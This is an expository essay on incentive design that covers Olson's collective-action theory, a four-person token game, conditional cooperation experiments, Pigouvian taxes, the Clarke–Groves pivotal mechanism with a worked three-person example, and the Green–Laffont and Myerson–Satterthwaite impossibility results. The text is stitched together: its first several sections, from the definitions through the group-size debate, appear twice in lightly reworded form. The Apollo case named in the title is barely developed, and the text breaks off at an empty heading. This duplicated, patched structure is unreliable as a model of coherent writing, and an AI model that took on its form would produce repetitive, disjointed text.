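# Incentive design: how institutions make self-interest serve the group, with the Apollo programme as a case

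## Why individual interest and the group's interest diverge

Incentive design is the practice of arranging rules, payments, penalties and rivalry so that people pursuing their own interests also serve a group's interests. Economists study its formal side as mechanism design and contract theory. It is needed wherever many parties would gain from a common result but each would rather someone else paid for it, as with flood defences or a military alliance. The people who ran Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, faced the same problem among politicians, government engineers and private firms.

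Such a group usually wants a *collective good*, a benefit that everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) defined it as a good that cannot feasibly be kept from the other members once one member has it. A *free rider* is someone who enjoys the good without contributing. Campbell's textbook *Incentives* gives the example of a town of 50,000 people and a fireworks display that costs $100,000. Two dollars from each resident would pay for it, and most residents would gladly give two dollars to see fireworks. But each would do better by keeping the money and watching anyway, so a town that relies on the market gets no display.

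The same conflict appears when one party hires another. The *principal* wants a task done, and the *agent* who does it may have other aims. Campbell compares an airline pilot, who wants to land safely as much as any passenger does, with a mechanic, who is not on the flight and may be tempted to skimp on the inspection. Rules are *incentive compatible* when honest or cooperative behaviour is each agent's best choice. They must also meet a *participation constraint*, which requires that an agent do at least as well by joining as by staying out.

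In game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) calls each player's choice in such a set a "best response" to the others' choices. The *group optimum* is the set of choices that gives the group the largest total payoff. The equilibrium and the optimum can differ greatly, as a small game shows.

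### The four-person token game

Four people hold 20 tokens each. Each decides, alone and at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put in a common pot. A token kept is worth 1 to its holder. A token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, including those who put in nothing. If *c* stands for a player's own contribution, that player ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

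When each player puts in either everything or nothing, the results are these:

| Players who put in all 20 | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |

The group earns the most in the bottom row. But each token a player puts into the pot returns only 0.4 to that player, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other three do. If the others contribute everything, a player gets 44 by keeping all 20 tokens and 32 by contributing them. If the others contribute nothing, the player gets 20 by keeping them and 8 by contributing them. The difference is always 12, or 20 tokens at 0.6 each. Keeping everything is therefore a player's best choice whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium is the top row, where nobody contributes and each player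 ends with 20.

The dilemma arises only when each member's return on a contributed token is below 1 but above one divided by the number of players, which is 0.25 here. If the return is above 1, a player gains by contributing. If it is below 0.25, a contributed token produces less for the whole group than a token kept, so the group is better off without contributions.

Suppose the four agree to put in 20 tokens each. If a member's only alternative is to keep 20 tokens and get nothing from the pot, the agreement meets the participation constraint, because each member gets 32 by joining. But it is not incentive compatible, because a member who breaks it while the others keep it gets 44. The participation constraint also fails if someone can stay out of the agreement and still draw on the pot, as a country outside a climate treaty still benefits from a cooler planet.

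### Olson's argument about group size

Before 1965 many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest. Olson argued that this does not follow, even if every member is rational and all agree on the goal. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008), a dictionary entry that restates the theory, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price with or without paying dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so the farmer keeps the money.

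Group size matters because it affects each member's share of the benefit. Write *V* for the value of the good to the whole group, *F* for the fraction that goes to one member, and *C* for the cost. That member will provide the good alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Even then, the member buys less than would be best for the group, stopping when their own share of the added benefit equals the added cost. Someone who receives a tenth of the benefit stops buying when one more dollar of spending would still bring the group ten dollars.

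Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. The token game becomes privileged if one player receives 1.2 from every token in the pot while the other three still receive 0.4. That player now puts in all 20 tokens and ends with 24, more than the 20 from keeping them. The other three put in nothing and end with 28 each. The member who values the good most pays for it and ends with less than the others, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it might explain why large countries bear outsized shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

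In an *intermediate* group, no member would provide the collective good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, and the outcome depends on bargaining. A *latent* group is so large that nobody notices one member's absence. As a group grows, each member's share shrinks, a handful of members are less likely to gain enough to provide the good themselves, and organising everyone costs more. If a token in the pot is always worth 1.6 to the group in total, each player gets back 0.4 in a group of four and 0.04 in a group of forty.

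Latent groups do sometimes act, which Olson explained by *selective incentives*, rewards given only to those who contribute or penalties imposed only on those who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations collected most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that associated cooperatives paid to farmers. Medical and legal associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. States likewise rely on compulsory taxes, and Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism.

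A collective good for one group may be a loss to everyone else, so "group optimum" always means the optimum for a particular group. A tariff on a crop, for example, helps its growers but raises prices for buyers. *Group size paradox* (Pecorino, 2025) describes how small, concentrated interests tend to beat large, diffuse ones in politics because they are better at organising their own lobbying.

### Do larger groups really do worse?

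The best-known reply comes from the sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), who argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it.

Some researchers think Olson is right that larger groups are less likely to provide a shared good if its cost rises with the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department whose members share computer terminals at $500 each. In a department of 10 that needs five terminals, one more terminal raises the buyer's own chance of finding a free one by a tenth, so the purchase makes sense only for someone who values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, the buyer would have to value it at more than $50,000.

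Other goods cost the same however many people benefit from them. A bridge is the usual example. A tax loophole is another, since lobbying for it costs about the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. The number of other beneficiaries is irrelevant to the person deciding, and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres that could join an international network if a single user paid the fee, and suppose that one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money. The chance that a centre with *n* users contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 users, about 60% for 100, and close to certainty for 1,000.

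A larger group may need fewer contributors. Suppose a group wants to buy a $125 software package, and its members would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give the same amount, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $1, the 20 most willing members are enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most willing are enough in a group of 10,000, because a larger group has more people who would give well above the average.

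Olson partly anticipated this in a footnote. He conceded that a single member might provide a large group with a good that has a low fixed cost, but he called the case empirically trivial and added that the amount would be a minute fraction of the optimum. So the two sides differ partly on how common such goods are and partly on what counts as doing worse. Suppose forty people play the token game and each still gets 0.4 from every token. The private loss from contributing is still 0.6, but a token in the pot is now worth 16 to the group. The larger group is no less likely to contribute, but it forgoes far more when it does not. It seems to me that Olson's claim holds in the sense that larger groups forgo more, but not as a flat statement that they achieve less.

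## Why individual interest and the group's interest diverge

Incentive design means arranging rules, payments, penalties and rivalry so that people who pursue their own ends also serve a group's. Economists study its formal side as mechanism design and contract theory. Groups need it wherever many parties would gain from a common result but each would rather somebody else paid, as with flood defences or a military alliance. The people who ran Apollo, the American programme that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, faced the same problem among politicians, government engineers and private firms.

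Such a group usually wants a *collective good*, a benefit that everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. The economist Mancur Olson's test, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that once one member has the good, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. A *free rider* is someone who enjoys the good without contributing. Campbell's textbook *Incentives* gives the example of a town of 50,000 people and a fireworks display that costs $100,000. Two dollars from each resident would pay for it, and most residents might gladly give that much to see the fireworks. But each would do better still by keeping the money and watching anyway, so a town that relies on the market gets no display.

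The same conflict appears when one party hires another. A *principal* wants a task done; an *agent* does it and may have other aims. Campbell compares an airline pilot, who wants to land safely as much as any passenger, with a mechanic, who is not on the flight and may skimp on the inspection. Rules are *incentive compatible* when honest or cooperative behaviour is each agent's best choice. They must also meet a *participation constraint*, which means that an agent has to do at least as well by joining as by staying out.

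Two more terms come from game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) calls each player's choice in an equilibrium a "best response" to the others' choices. The *group optimum* is the set of choices that gives the group the largest total payoff. An equilibrium can give the group a much smaller total payoff than the group optimum, as a small game shows.

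### The four-person token game

Four people hold 20 tokens each. Each decides, alone and at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put in a common pot. A token kept is worth 1 to its holder. A token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, including those who put in nothing. If *c* stands for a player's own contribution, that player ends with

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

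When each player puts in either everything or nothing, the results are these:

| Players who put in all 20 | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 80 |
| One | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| Three | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Four | 32 | – | 128 |

The group does best in the bottom row. But a player who moves one token into the pot gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the other three do. If the others contribute all their tokens, a player ends with 44 by keeping all 20 tokens and 32 by contributing them. If the others contribute nothing, the player ends with 20 by keeping the tokens and 8 by contributing them. The difference is 12 each time, or 0.6 for each of the 20 tokens. Each player therefore does best by keeping everything, and the only Nash equilibrium is the top row, where nobody contributes and each player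 ends with 20.

The dilemma arises only when the return to each member from a contributed token is below 1 but above one divided by the number of players, here 0.25. If the return is above 1, a player gains by contributing. If it is below 0.25, a contributed token produces less for the group than a kept one, so the group has no reason to want contributions.

Suppose the four agree to put in 20 tokens each. If anyone who stays out keeps their 20 tokens but gets nothing from the pot, the agreement meets the participation constraint, because members get 32 by joining and 20 by staying out. It is not incentive compatible, because a member who puts in nothing while the others put in 20 gets 44. If someone can stay out of the agreement and still draw on the pot, as a country outside a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' cuts, the participation constraint fails as well.

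### Olson's argument about group size

Before 1965 many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would act on it, much as one person acts on a private interest. Olson argued that this does not follow, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A farmer gets the higher price with or without paying dues to the farm lobby, and one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so the farmer does not pay.

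Group size matters because it affects each member's share of the benefit. If *V* is the value of the good to the whole group, *F* the fraction that goes to one member, and *C* the cost, that member will provide the good alone when *F* × *V* is greater than *C*. Even then, the member stops too early, when their share of the next gain equals its cost. Someone who receives a tenth of the benefit stops spending when another dollar would still bring the group about ten dollars.

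Olson called a group *privileged* if at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. The players in the token game become a privileged group if one of them receives 1.2 from every token in the pot while the other three still receive 0.4. That player now puts in all 20 tokens and ends with 24, rather than the 20 from keeping them. The other three put in nothing and end with 28 each. The member who values the good most pays for it and ends up with less than the others, a pattern Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He thought it could help explain why large countries seem to bear disproportionate shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations.

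In an *intermediate* group, no member would pay for the good alone, but the members are few enough to notice who contributes, and the group may or may not provide it. A *latent* group is so large that nobody notices if one member doesn't contribute. As a group grows, each member's share of the good shrinks, it becomes less likely that a few members would gain enough to cover the cost themselves, and organising everyone costs more. If a token put in the pot is worth 1.6 tokens to the group in total, whatever the group's size, each player gets back 0.4 tokens in a group of four and 0.04 in a group of forty.

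Latent groups do sometimes act. Olson explained this by *selective incentives*, which are rewards that go only to people who do their part or penalties that fall only on people who don't. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations collected most of their dues by deducting them from the rebates that associated cooperatives paid to farmers. Medical and legal associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance. States similarly rely on compulsory taxes, and Olson pointed out that no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the strength of patriotism.

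Self-interest in this theory includes money, status, career, and the survival of a person, a firm or a government. Olson counted prestige and friendship among the selective incentives, since colleagues can shun one member and honour another, though he expected this to work mainly in groups small enough for people to know each other. But if every motive counts as self-interest, no behaviour could contradict the theory. Olson left moral motives out of his own explanations partly because nobody can observe them well enough to test a claim that rests on them. Explanations based on status or survival likewise need observable evidence, such as a promotion, a lost election or a cancelled contract.

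A collective good for one group may be a loss to everyone else, so a "group optimum" is always the optimum for a particular group. A tariff that helps a crop's growers, for example, raises prices for its buyers. Pecorino (2025), in *Group size paradox*, writes that small, concentrated interests tend to beat diffuse ones in politics because they are better at organising their own lobbying.

### Do larger groups really do worse?

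The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of group size depends on whether the good costs more when more people share it.

Oliver and Marwell think Olson is right that larger groups are less likely to act when the cost of a good rises with the number of people who share it. Their example is a university department that shares computer terminals costing $500 each. In a department of 10, buying one more terminal gives the buyer an extra tenth of full access, so the purchase makes sense only for someone who values full access at more than $5,000. In a department of 100, the buyer would have to value it at more than $50,000.

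Some goods cost the same however many people enjoy them. A bridge is the usual example. A tax loophole is another, since the lobbying may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand. The number of other beneficiaries doesn't matter to a person deciding whether to pay for such a good, and a larger group is more likely to contain somebody willing to pay. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer centres that could join an international network if a single user paid the fee, and suppose that one user in a hundred has both the interest and the funds. The chance that a centre with *n* users contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 users, about 60% for 100, and close to certainty for 1,000.

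Larger groups may need fewer contributors. Suppose a group wants a $125 software package and its members would give $5 each on average. If everyone would give the same amount, it takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $1, 20 people are enough in a group of 100 and 16 in a group of 10,000, because a larger group has more people willing to give far more than the average.

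Olson partly anticipated this. In a footnote he conceded that a single member might provide a large group with a cheap good of fixed cost, but he called the case empirically trivial and added that the amount would be a minute fraction of the optimum. So the dispute is partly about how common such goods are and partly about what counts as doing worse. Suppose forty people play the token game and each still gets 0.4 from every token. Contributing a token still costs the contributor 0.6, but each token is now worth 16 to the group. Members of the larger group are no less likely to contribute, but the group loses far more when they don't. Olson's claim that larger groups do worse seems to hold for the shortfall from the optimum, but for goods of this kind it fails for the amount supplied.

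Larger groups can be more effective than smaller ones even when the prize is divisible, if effort becomes steeply more burdensome for each person. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that lobby against each other and found that this holds, however private the prize, once the burden rises at least as steeply as the square of effort. Many people who each do a little can then outwork a few who each do a lot, even though each of the many has less to gain. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* also reports laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided the good as small groups did, even though one person's contribution made almost no difference.

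### How people play without any institution

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". As a prediction for the token game, the thesis is wrong from the first round, when people usually contribute between 40% and 60% of their tokens, or 8 to 12 out of 20. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) takes this range from John Ledyard's 1995 survey of such experiments.

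When the same people play round after round, contributions tend to fall. The usual explanation starts from a method that Urs Fischbacher and colleagues introduced in 2001, in which each player states how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half of the 44 players were *conditional cooperators*, who give more when the others give more, and about a third were free riders, according to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found the pattern largely stable. Across the replications, conditional cooperation is the most common type, free riding is frequent, and people who give generously whatever the others do are very rare.

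A mixture like this is enough to produce the decline. Suppose one free rider plays the token game with three players who each give what the other three gave on average in the previous round. If those three start at 12 tokens, each sees an average of 8 and gives 8 in the second round. They then give 5.3, 3.6 and 2.4 in the next three rounds. By the fifth round the group is close to the equilibrium, although three of its four members were willing to match any level of cooperation. If the free rider were replaced by a fourth matcher, contributions would stay at 12 indefinitely.

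Real groups split in roughly this way. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, and each player could contribute up to 12 lempiras per round. Contributions settled at a lasting low level in some groups and a lasting high level in others. The average contribution can therefore fall even while some groups keep contributing a lot.

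The share of people who count as cooperators depends on the definition used. The *New Categories* survey put the game to 265 people in Hungary, most of them students. Under the 2001 rules, 80% of them were conditional cooperators. Only 43% matched the others' contributions exactly, and another 14% always gave the same as the others or less, which harms a group almost as surely as outright free riding. Nobody in this survey played for money, so its percentages are weaker evidence than the pattern in Thöni and Volk's pooled data.

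A more serious doubt is whether players understand the game. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation* describes two studies in which people played against computers, so their contributions helped nobody, yet about half still behaved as conditional cooperators. But the *New Categories* survey cites an experiment in which players who learned that giving nothing would earn them the most gave as much as players without that information. Confusion probably explains some of the measured cooperation, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Baader, Gächter and colleagues had people play 64 different dilemmas and found that most put a positive weight on other people's payoffs. People also cooperated conditionally more often when they had less to gain by defecting, so the trait is not fixed and a designer can influence it.

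### What a designer can change

Changing the *payoffs* is the most direct approach. In the token game, a bonus of slightly more than 0.6 for each token in the pot makes contributing every token each player's best choice. Campbell's general rule is to charge people for the costs their decisions impose on others and pay them for the benefits. Under that rule the bonus would be 1.2, because each token in the pot gives the other three players a total of 1.2.

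A designer can also change what people observe. Campbell describes a pizza shop whose absent owner suspects the staff of pocketing cash. The owner puts up a sign offering a free pizza to any customer who does not get a receipt, and the customers then monitor the staff for her.

*How long people deal with each other* affects whether they free ride, because a player who will meet the same partners again can lose later what free riding gains now. Partners can respond only to defections they see, and the effect is stronger where players can pay to punish free riders.

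The remaining lever is a rival. A prize for the group that contributes more raises the value of each contributed token above 0.4. Fear of losing can have the same effect without a prize, as fear of losing to the Soviet space programme did for Apollo. Rivalry has a drawback that the other levers need not have, because when both groups respond, part of each side's extra effort only cancels the other's.

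## Taxes and payments for effects on others

Campbell's rule of charging people for their effects on others is an old idea. Economists call such charges *Pigouvian taxes* after Arthur Pigou, who argued for them at Cambridge in the early twentieth century. A designer who knows how large the effect is can set the tax with simple arithmetic. Usually, though, the people who will pay or receive the money hold some of that information, and they may gain by misstating it.

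### What a Pigouvian tax requires

Suppose a factory gains 10 from its first tonne of emissions, 9 from its second and so on down to 1 from its tenth, while each tonne does 4.5 of damage to people downstream. Left alone, the factory emits 10 tonnes. Emitting 6 tonnes is best for the factory and its neighbours combined, since the sixth tonne is worth 5 to the factory and the seventh only 4. A tax of 4.5 per tonne makes it in the factory's own interest to stop at 6. A subsidy of 4.5 for every tonne it cuts would give the same result, but the factory would receive money instead of paying it.

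To set this tax, a regulator needs to know only the damage per tonne. Suppose instead that the damage grows, so that the first tonne does 1 of damage, the second 2 and the tenth 10. The fifth tonne is still worth emitting (6 to the factory against 5 of damage) but the sixth is not (5 against 6), so the optimum is 5 tonnes and the tax has to lie between 5 and 6. The regulator can't work that out without knowing the factory's gains, which only the factory knows. If the factory understates each gain by 4, the regulator will calculate an optimum of 3 tonnes and set a tax of about 3.5. The factory will then emit 7 tonnes and keep 24.5 after tax, compared with 12.5 if it had been honest and faced a tax of 5.5. If the regulator sets a quota instead, the factory gains by overstating, since adding 4 to each gain would get it a quota of 7 tonnes.

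According to the Nobel Prize organisation's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), a company that claims high costs of cutting emissions has to accept a low level of activity in return, since otherwise every company would make the same claim.

The problem is worse for a collective good such as a bridge. In the token game, the designer could work out the right bonus from the rules, which state what a token is worth to everybody. For a bridge, the designer has to ask people what it is worth to them. People who expect to pay in proportion to their answer will name a low figure. If the answer doesn't affect what they pay, those who want the bridge can name as high a figure as they like.

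### The Clarke–Groves rule

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates the way around this problem to 1961–1973, when William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves published the rules now named after them. Under these rules, what a person pays depends on everyone else's reports, and the person's own report affects the payment only by changing the decision.

Clarke's version, the *pivotal mechanism*, decides whether a group builds a project of fixed cost. The members agree in advance how to split the cost. Each reports what the project is worth to them, and subtracting their cost share gives a net value, which may be negative. If the net values add up to zero or more, the group builds. For each member, the organiser checks what the others' reports alone would have decided. Members who made no difference pay nothing beyond their cost share. A member whose report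 changed the decision is *pivotal* and pays a tax equal to the loss the change imposes on the others, going by their reports.

Under this rule, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the others do. To prove this, suppose a member's true net value is *v* and the net values the others report sum to *S*.

- If *S* is zero or more, the others alone would build. When the project goes ahead, the member gets *v* and pays no tax. When the member's report blocks it, the member gets nothing and pays *S*. Going ahead is better by *v* + *S*.
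- If *S* is negative, the others alone would not build. When the member's report carries the project, the member gets *v* and pays a tax the size of *S*, which leaves *v* + *S*. When the project fails, the member gets and pays nothing. Going ahead is again better by *v* + *S*.

So the member wants the project exactly when *v* + *S* is at least zero, and the group builds it exactly when the member's *reported* net value plus *S* is at least zero. Reporting *v* therefore leads to the decision the member wants, whether or not the others are honest.

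Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, analyse Groves's version, which uses a subsidy and no tax. If the project goes ahead, each member receives *S*, the sum of the others' reported net values, in addition to their own net value *v*, for a total of *v* + *S*. If it fails, each gets nothing. Clarke's rule also subtracts *S* whenever *S* is positive, whether or not the project goes ahead. Such a deduction doesn't change a member's incentive to report truthfully as long as it depends only on what the others report.

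### Three people and a project that costs 90

Ada, Ben and Cal are considering a project that costs 90, or 30 each. It is worth 50 to Ada, 40 to Ben and 5 to Cal.

| | Value | Net value | Others' net total | Tax | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50 | +20 | −15 | 15 | +5 |
| Ben | 40 | +10 | −5 | 5 | +5 |
| Cal | 5 | −25 | +30 | 0 | −25 |
| Group | 95 | +5 | – | 20 | −15 |

The net values add up to +5, so they build. Without Ada, the total would have been −15 and the others would have refused, so she pays 15. Without Ben, the total would have been −5, so he pays 5. Cal doesn't change the decision and pays no tax.

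Nobody can do better by changing only their own report. If Ada reports +50, she still pays 15. If she reports +10 to look less keen, the project fails and she loses her gain of 5. Cal could stop the project only by reporting a net value below −30, and would then owe a tax of 30 to avoid a loss of 25.

The project adds 5 to the group, but the tax takes out 20, so the three end up 15 worse off in total than if nobody had proposed it. Returning the 20 in equal parts would fail because members could then raise their refunds by lying. If Cal reports −29 instead of −25, the total is +1 and the project still goes ahead, but Ada's tax rises to 19 and Ben's to 9, so Cal's third of the tax rises from 6.67 to 9.33. The money has to go to somebody with no say in the project, a *budget breaker* such as the next village. Green and Laffont note that if a government can recover or return the payments without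 affecting anyone's report, the only drawback is their effect on the distribution of income.

Cal also objects to paying 30 for something worth 5, and would rather have stayed out. The rule is incentive compatible but does not meet the participation constraint.

### Overstating in pairs, and the large group

Ada and Ben can escape the tax by both overstating their values. If each reports a net value of +25 or more, either report alone offsets Cal's −25, so neither Ada nor Ben is pivotal and neither pays. Ada ends with 20 and Ben with 10. The pact needs no enforcement because neither gains by going back to the truth. Ada's exaggeration removes Ben's tax and has no effect on her own, and Ben's does the same for her.

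The same trick can get a bad project approved. If the project were worth 40 to Ada, 35 to Ben and 5 to Cal, the net values would total −10, and the group would reject it if everyone reported honestly. If Ada and Ben each reported +25, the project would pass with no tax owed, and Cal would be worse off. Green and Laffont point out the same weakness in the subsidy version, where any two members can guarantee each other a large payment by announcing huge, fictitious values.

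People do not seem to find such pacts easily. In the laboratory experiment reported in *The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025), every participant knew everyone's preferences and one subgroup had a simple way to collude, yet participants colluded little until members of a subgroup could talk to each other. This is only modestly reassuring, because people with a common stake in a real project usually can talk.

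People still have a reason to report honestly in a large population, but a weaker one. A report matters to the person making it only if it changes the decision, and Green and Laffont observe that this becomes less likely as the population grows. They suggest asking a random sample and binding the government to the result. A small sample gives each report more influence and makes it harder for would-be colluders to find each other. The subsidies grow with the square of the sample size, while a mistaken decision hurts everyone outside the sample. Green and Laffont found that the best sample size grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In one of their simulations, where the planner expects the project to break even, the best sample is 1,300 people out of 100 million.

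### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that only Groves rules make honesty dominant and always lead to the right decision. Any rule that does both and also avoids the lost money would therefore have to be a Groves rule. Under these rules, each member receives the sum of the others' reported net values if the group builds, plus or minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports.

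It follows that no such rule balances the budget in every case, as an example with two people shows. Suppose the possible net values for Ada and Ben include +1 and −1, and consider the four combinations of those values. If both report +1, the two subsidies add up to 2. In the other three cases they add up to 0, because one +1 and one −1 cancel, and with two −1s nothing goes ahead. Ada's adjustment depends only on Ben's report and Ben's only on Ada's, so the adjustments in the two matching cases (+1 and +1, −1 and −1) have the same total as those in the two mixed cases. To balance the budget in all four cases, the subsidies would also need to have the same total in both pairs, but those totals are 2 and 0.

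The Green–Laffont theorem therefore shows that no scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy, reach the right decision and balance the budget for every possible set of values. Narrowing the set of possible values does not generally help. Holmstrom (1979) proved that Groves's scheme remains the only way to achieve the first two on smaller domains if they are smoothly connected, as when every value between two limits is possible. The theorem applies even if a government can compel everybody to take part.

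One solution is to require only that telling the truth be each member's best choice on average if the others also tell the truth, which is a weaker condition. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a rule meeting this condition can reach the right decision with a balanced budget if members are required to take part.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem about trades that either side can refuse. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only their own value for it, the two values are independent, and either person might value it more. No rule can then make honesty best for each on average, ensure trade whenever the buyer values the object more, leave both expecting to do at least as well as by walking away, and need no outside money, all at once. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, making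 every worthwhile trade happen would produce an average gain of about 16.7, but an outsider would have to add at least that much on average. Without outside money, the best rule allows trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's, which achieves about 84% of that gain.

Hoffmann and Renes, who had laboratory groups choose between decision rules for a public project, say that whether an efficient rule can be adopted depends mainly on private information and on people's outside options, meaning what they get if they refuse. *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* shows that if the alternative is a majority vote instead of no project, there may be a rule that reaches the right decision, balances the budget and leaves nobody expecting to lose. In the example above, Ada and Ben would outvote Cal, who would lose 25, so Cal would welcome a rule that took any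 less. People with a low willingness to pay do worst under majority rule, so they can be persuaded to accept something better.

### Groves–Ledyard: a balanced budget without dominance

Groves and John Ledyard gave up dominance in 1977. Chen and Plott (1996) describe their rule as one whose Nash equilibria are efficient and whose budget balances both in equilibrium and out of it. It applies to a good that comes in any quantity, such as hours of street lighting. Each member names an amount to add, possibly a negative one, and the group buys the total. Each then pays

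an equal share of the cost + (*γ*/2) × [ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (own number − others' average)² − variance of the others' numbers ],

where *n* is the number of members, at least three, and *γ* sets how heavily the rule penalises distance from the others. If Ada names 4, Ben 3 and Cal 2, and *γ* is 2, the bracket comes to 1 for Ada, −2 for Ben and 1 for Cal. Ada and Cal each pay 1 on top of their share and Ben receives 2. These sums add up to zero for any set of numbers.

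At a Nash equilibrium, each member's benefit from one more unit equals their share of its cost plus the extra penalty for moving further from the others. That extra penalty is *γ* times the difference between the member's number and the average of the whole group. These differences sum to zero across the group, so the members' benefits from one more unit add up to its full cost, which is the condition for the group optimum.

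The drawback is that Ada's best number now depends on what Ben and Cal name. She has to predict their numbers or learn over several rounds, and the rule doesn't guarantee that a member does better by taking part than by staying out. Learning appears to work when the penalty is large. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, reports that Chen and Plott's players quickly converged on the equilibrium at high values of *γ*, and that his own players also came close to it. Another balanced rule, by Mark Walker, was so unstable in Healy's experiment that players often ended with less than they had started with.

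### Do people report honestly?

Honesty is a dominant strategy under the pivotal mechanism, so in theory people will report their true values. *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) tested this directly. Participants in groups of five or ten were given positive or negative values for a project and then reported a value. Only about a tenth of the reports were honest, and 13 of the 20 people whose behaviour Healy summarises never reported their true value. The failure cost far more than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they left the reason open.

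Mori and Kawagoe (2001) offered one explanation for misreporting. Honesty is only weakly dominant, because in any given situation some false reports do exactly as well. In the example, Ada gets the same result from every net report of +15 or more, and Cal from every report above −30. Players who exaggerate and suffer no harm have no reason to stop, and they must understand the whole payoff structure to see that honesty is the only report that is never worse. So Mori and Kawagoe varied what players could see. When players had only an explanation of the rule, 16% of reports were honest, compared with 47% when they also had detailed payoff tables, according to Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. Giving players experience with a variety of values made their misreports smaller.

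Confusion therefore explains some of the false reports, but more than half the reports were false even when participants had the table in front of them. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, give another cause: the game has many Nash equilibria, and some lead to the wrong decision. Suppose Ada and Ben both report a net value of 0 and Cal reports −25. The project fails although it is worth 5 to the group. Neither Ada nor Ben gains by switching to the truth alone, since the reported total would still be negative (20 − 25 or 10 − 25). They call a rule *secure* if honesty is dominant and every Nash equilibrium gives the right outcome. They proved that secure rules can maximise the group's total for some goods that come in any quantity, but not for a yes-or-no project.

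*Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) compared a secure rule with the pivotal mechanism, using pairs of players. Healy reports that about half the pairs played the honest equilibrium under the pivotal mechanism, compared with 81% under the secure rule. Because the secure rule also made honesty strictly better than every alternative, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the number of equilibria and how much from the strength of the incentive.

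False reports do less harm when they don't change the decision. Healy tested five rules for deciding how much of a public good to provide, using groups of five people with private information. The good could be provided in any quantity. Under the Clarke–Groves rule, half the choices were honest, and the rest clustered around reports that would have earned the same. It was the most efficient of the five rules. Healy's explanation is that people respond to the average of what others did in the last few rounds and do not work out the equilibrium.

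For a yes-or-no project the evidence is less favourable. Homma and colleagues gave two players, who could see each other's values, values of 9 and 13 for a project costing 20. They compared the pivotal mechanism with simple voluntary contributions, which were returned if they did not cover the cost. In the journal version, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, contributions did better on efficiency, on participation and on the share of the possible gain that players obtained. But the pivotal mechanism could not have won on those measures even with two honest players, because the one with the value of 9 pays 10 and loses 1, and the other pays a tax of 1 that leaves the group. The result seems to me a fair measure of the rule's cost, but weaker evidence about how people behave under it.

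### Side payments between the players

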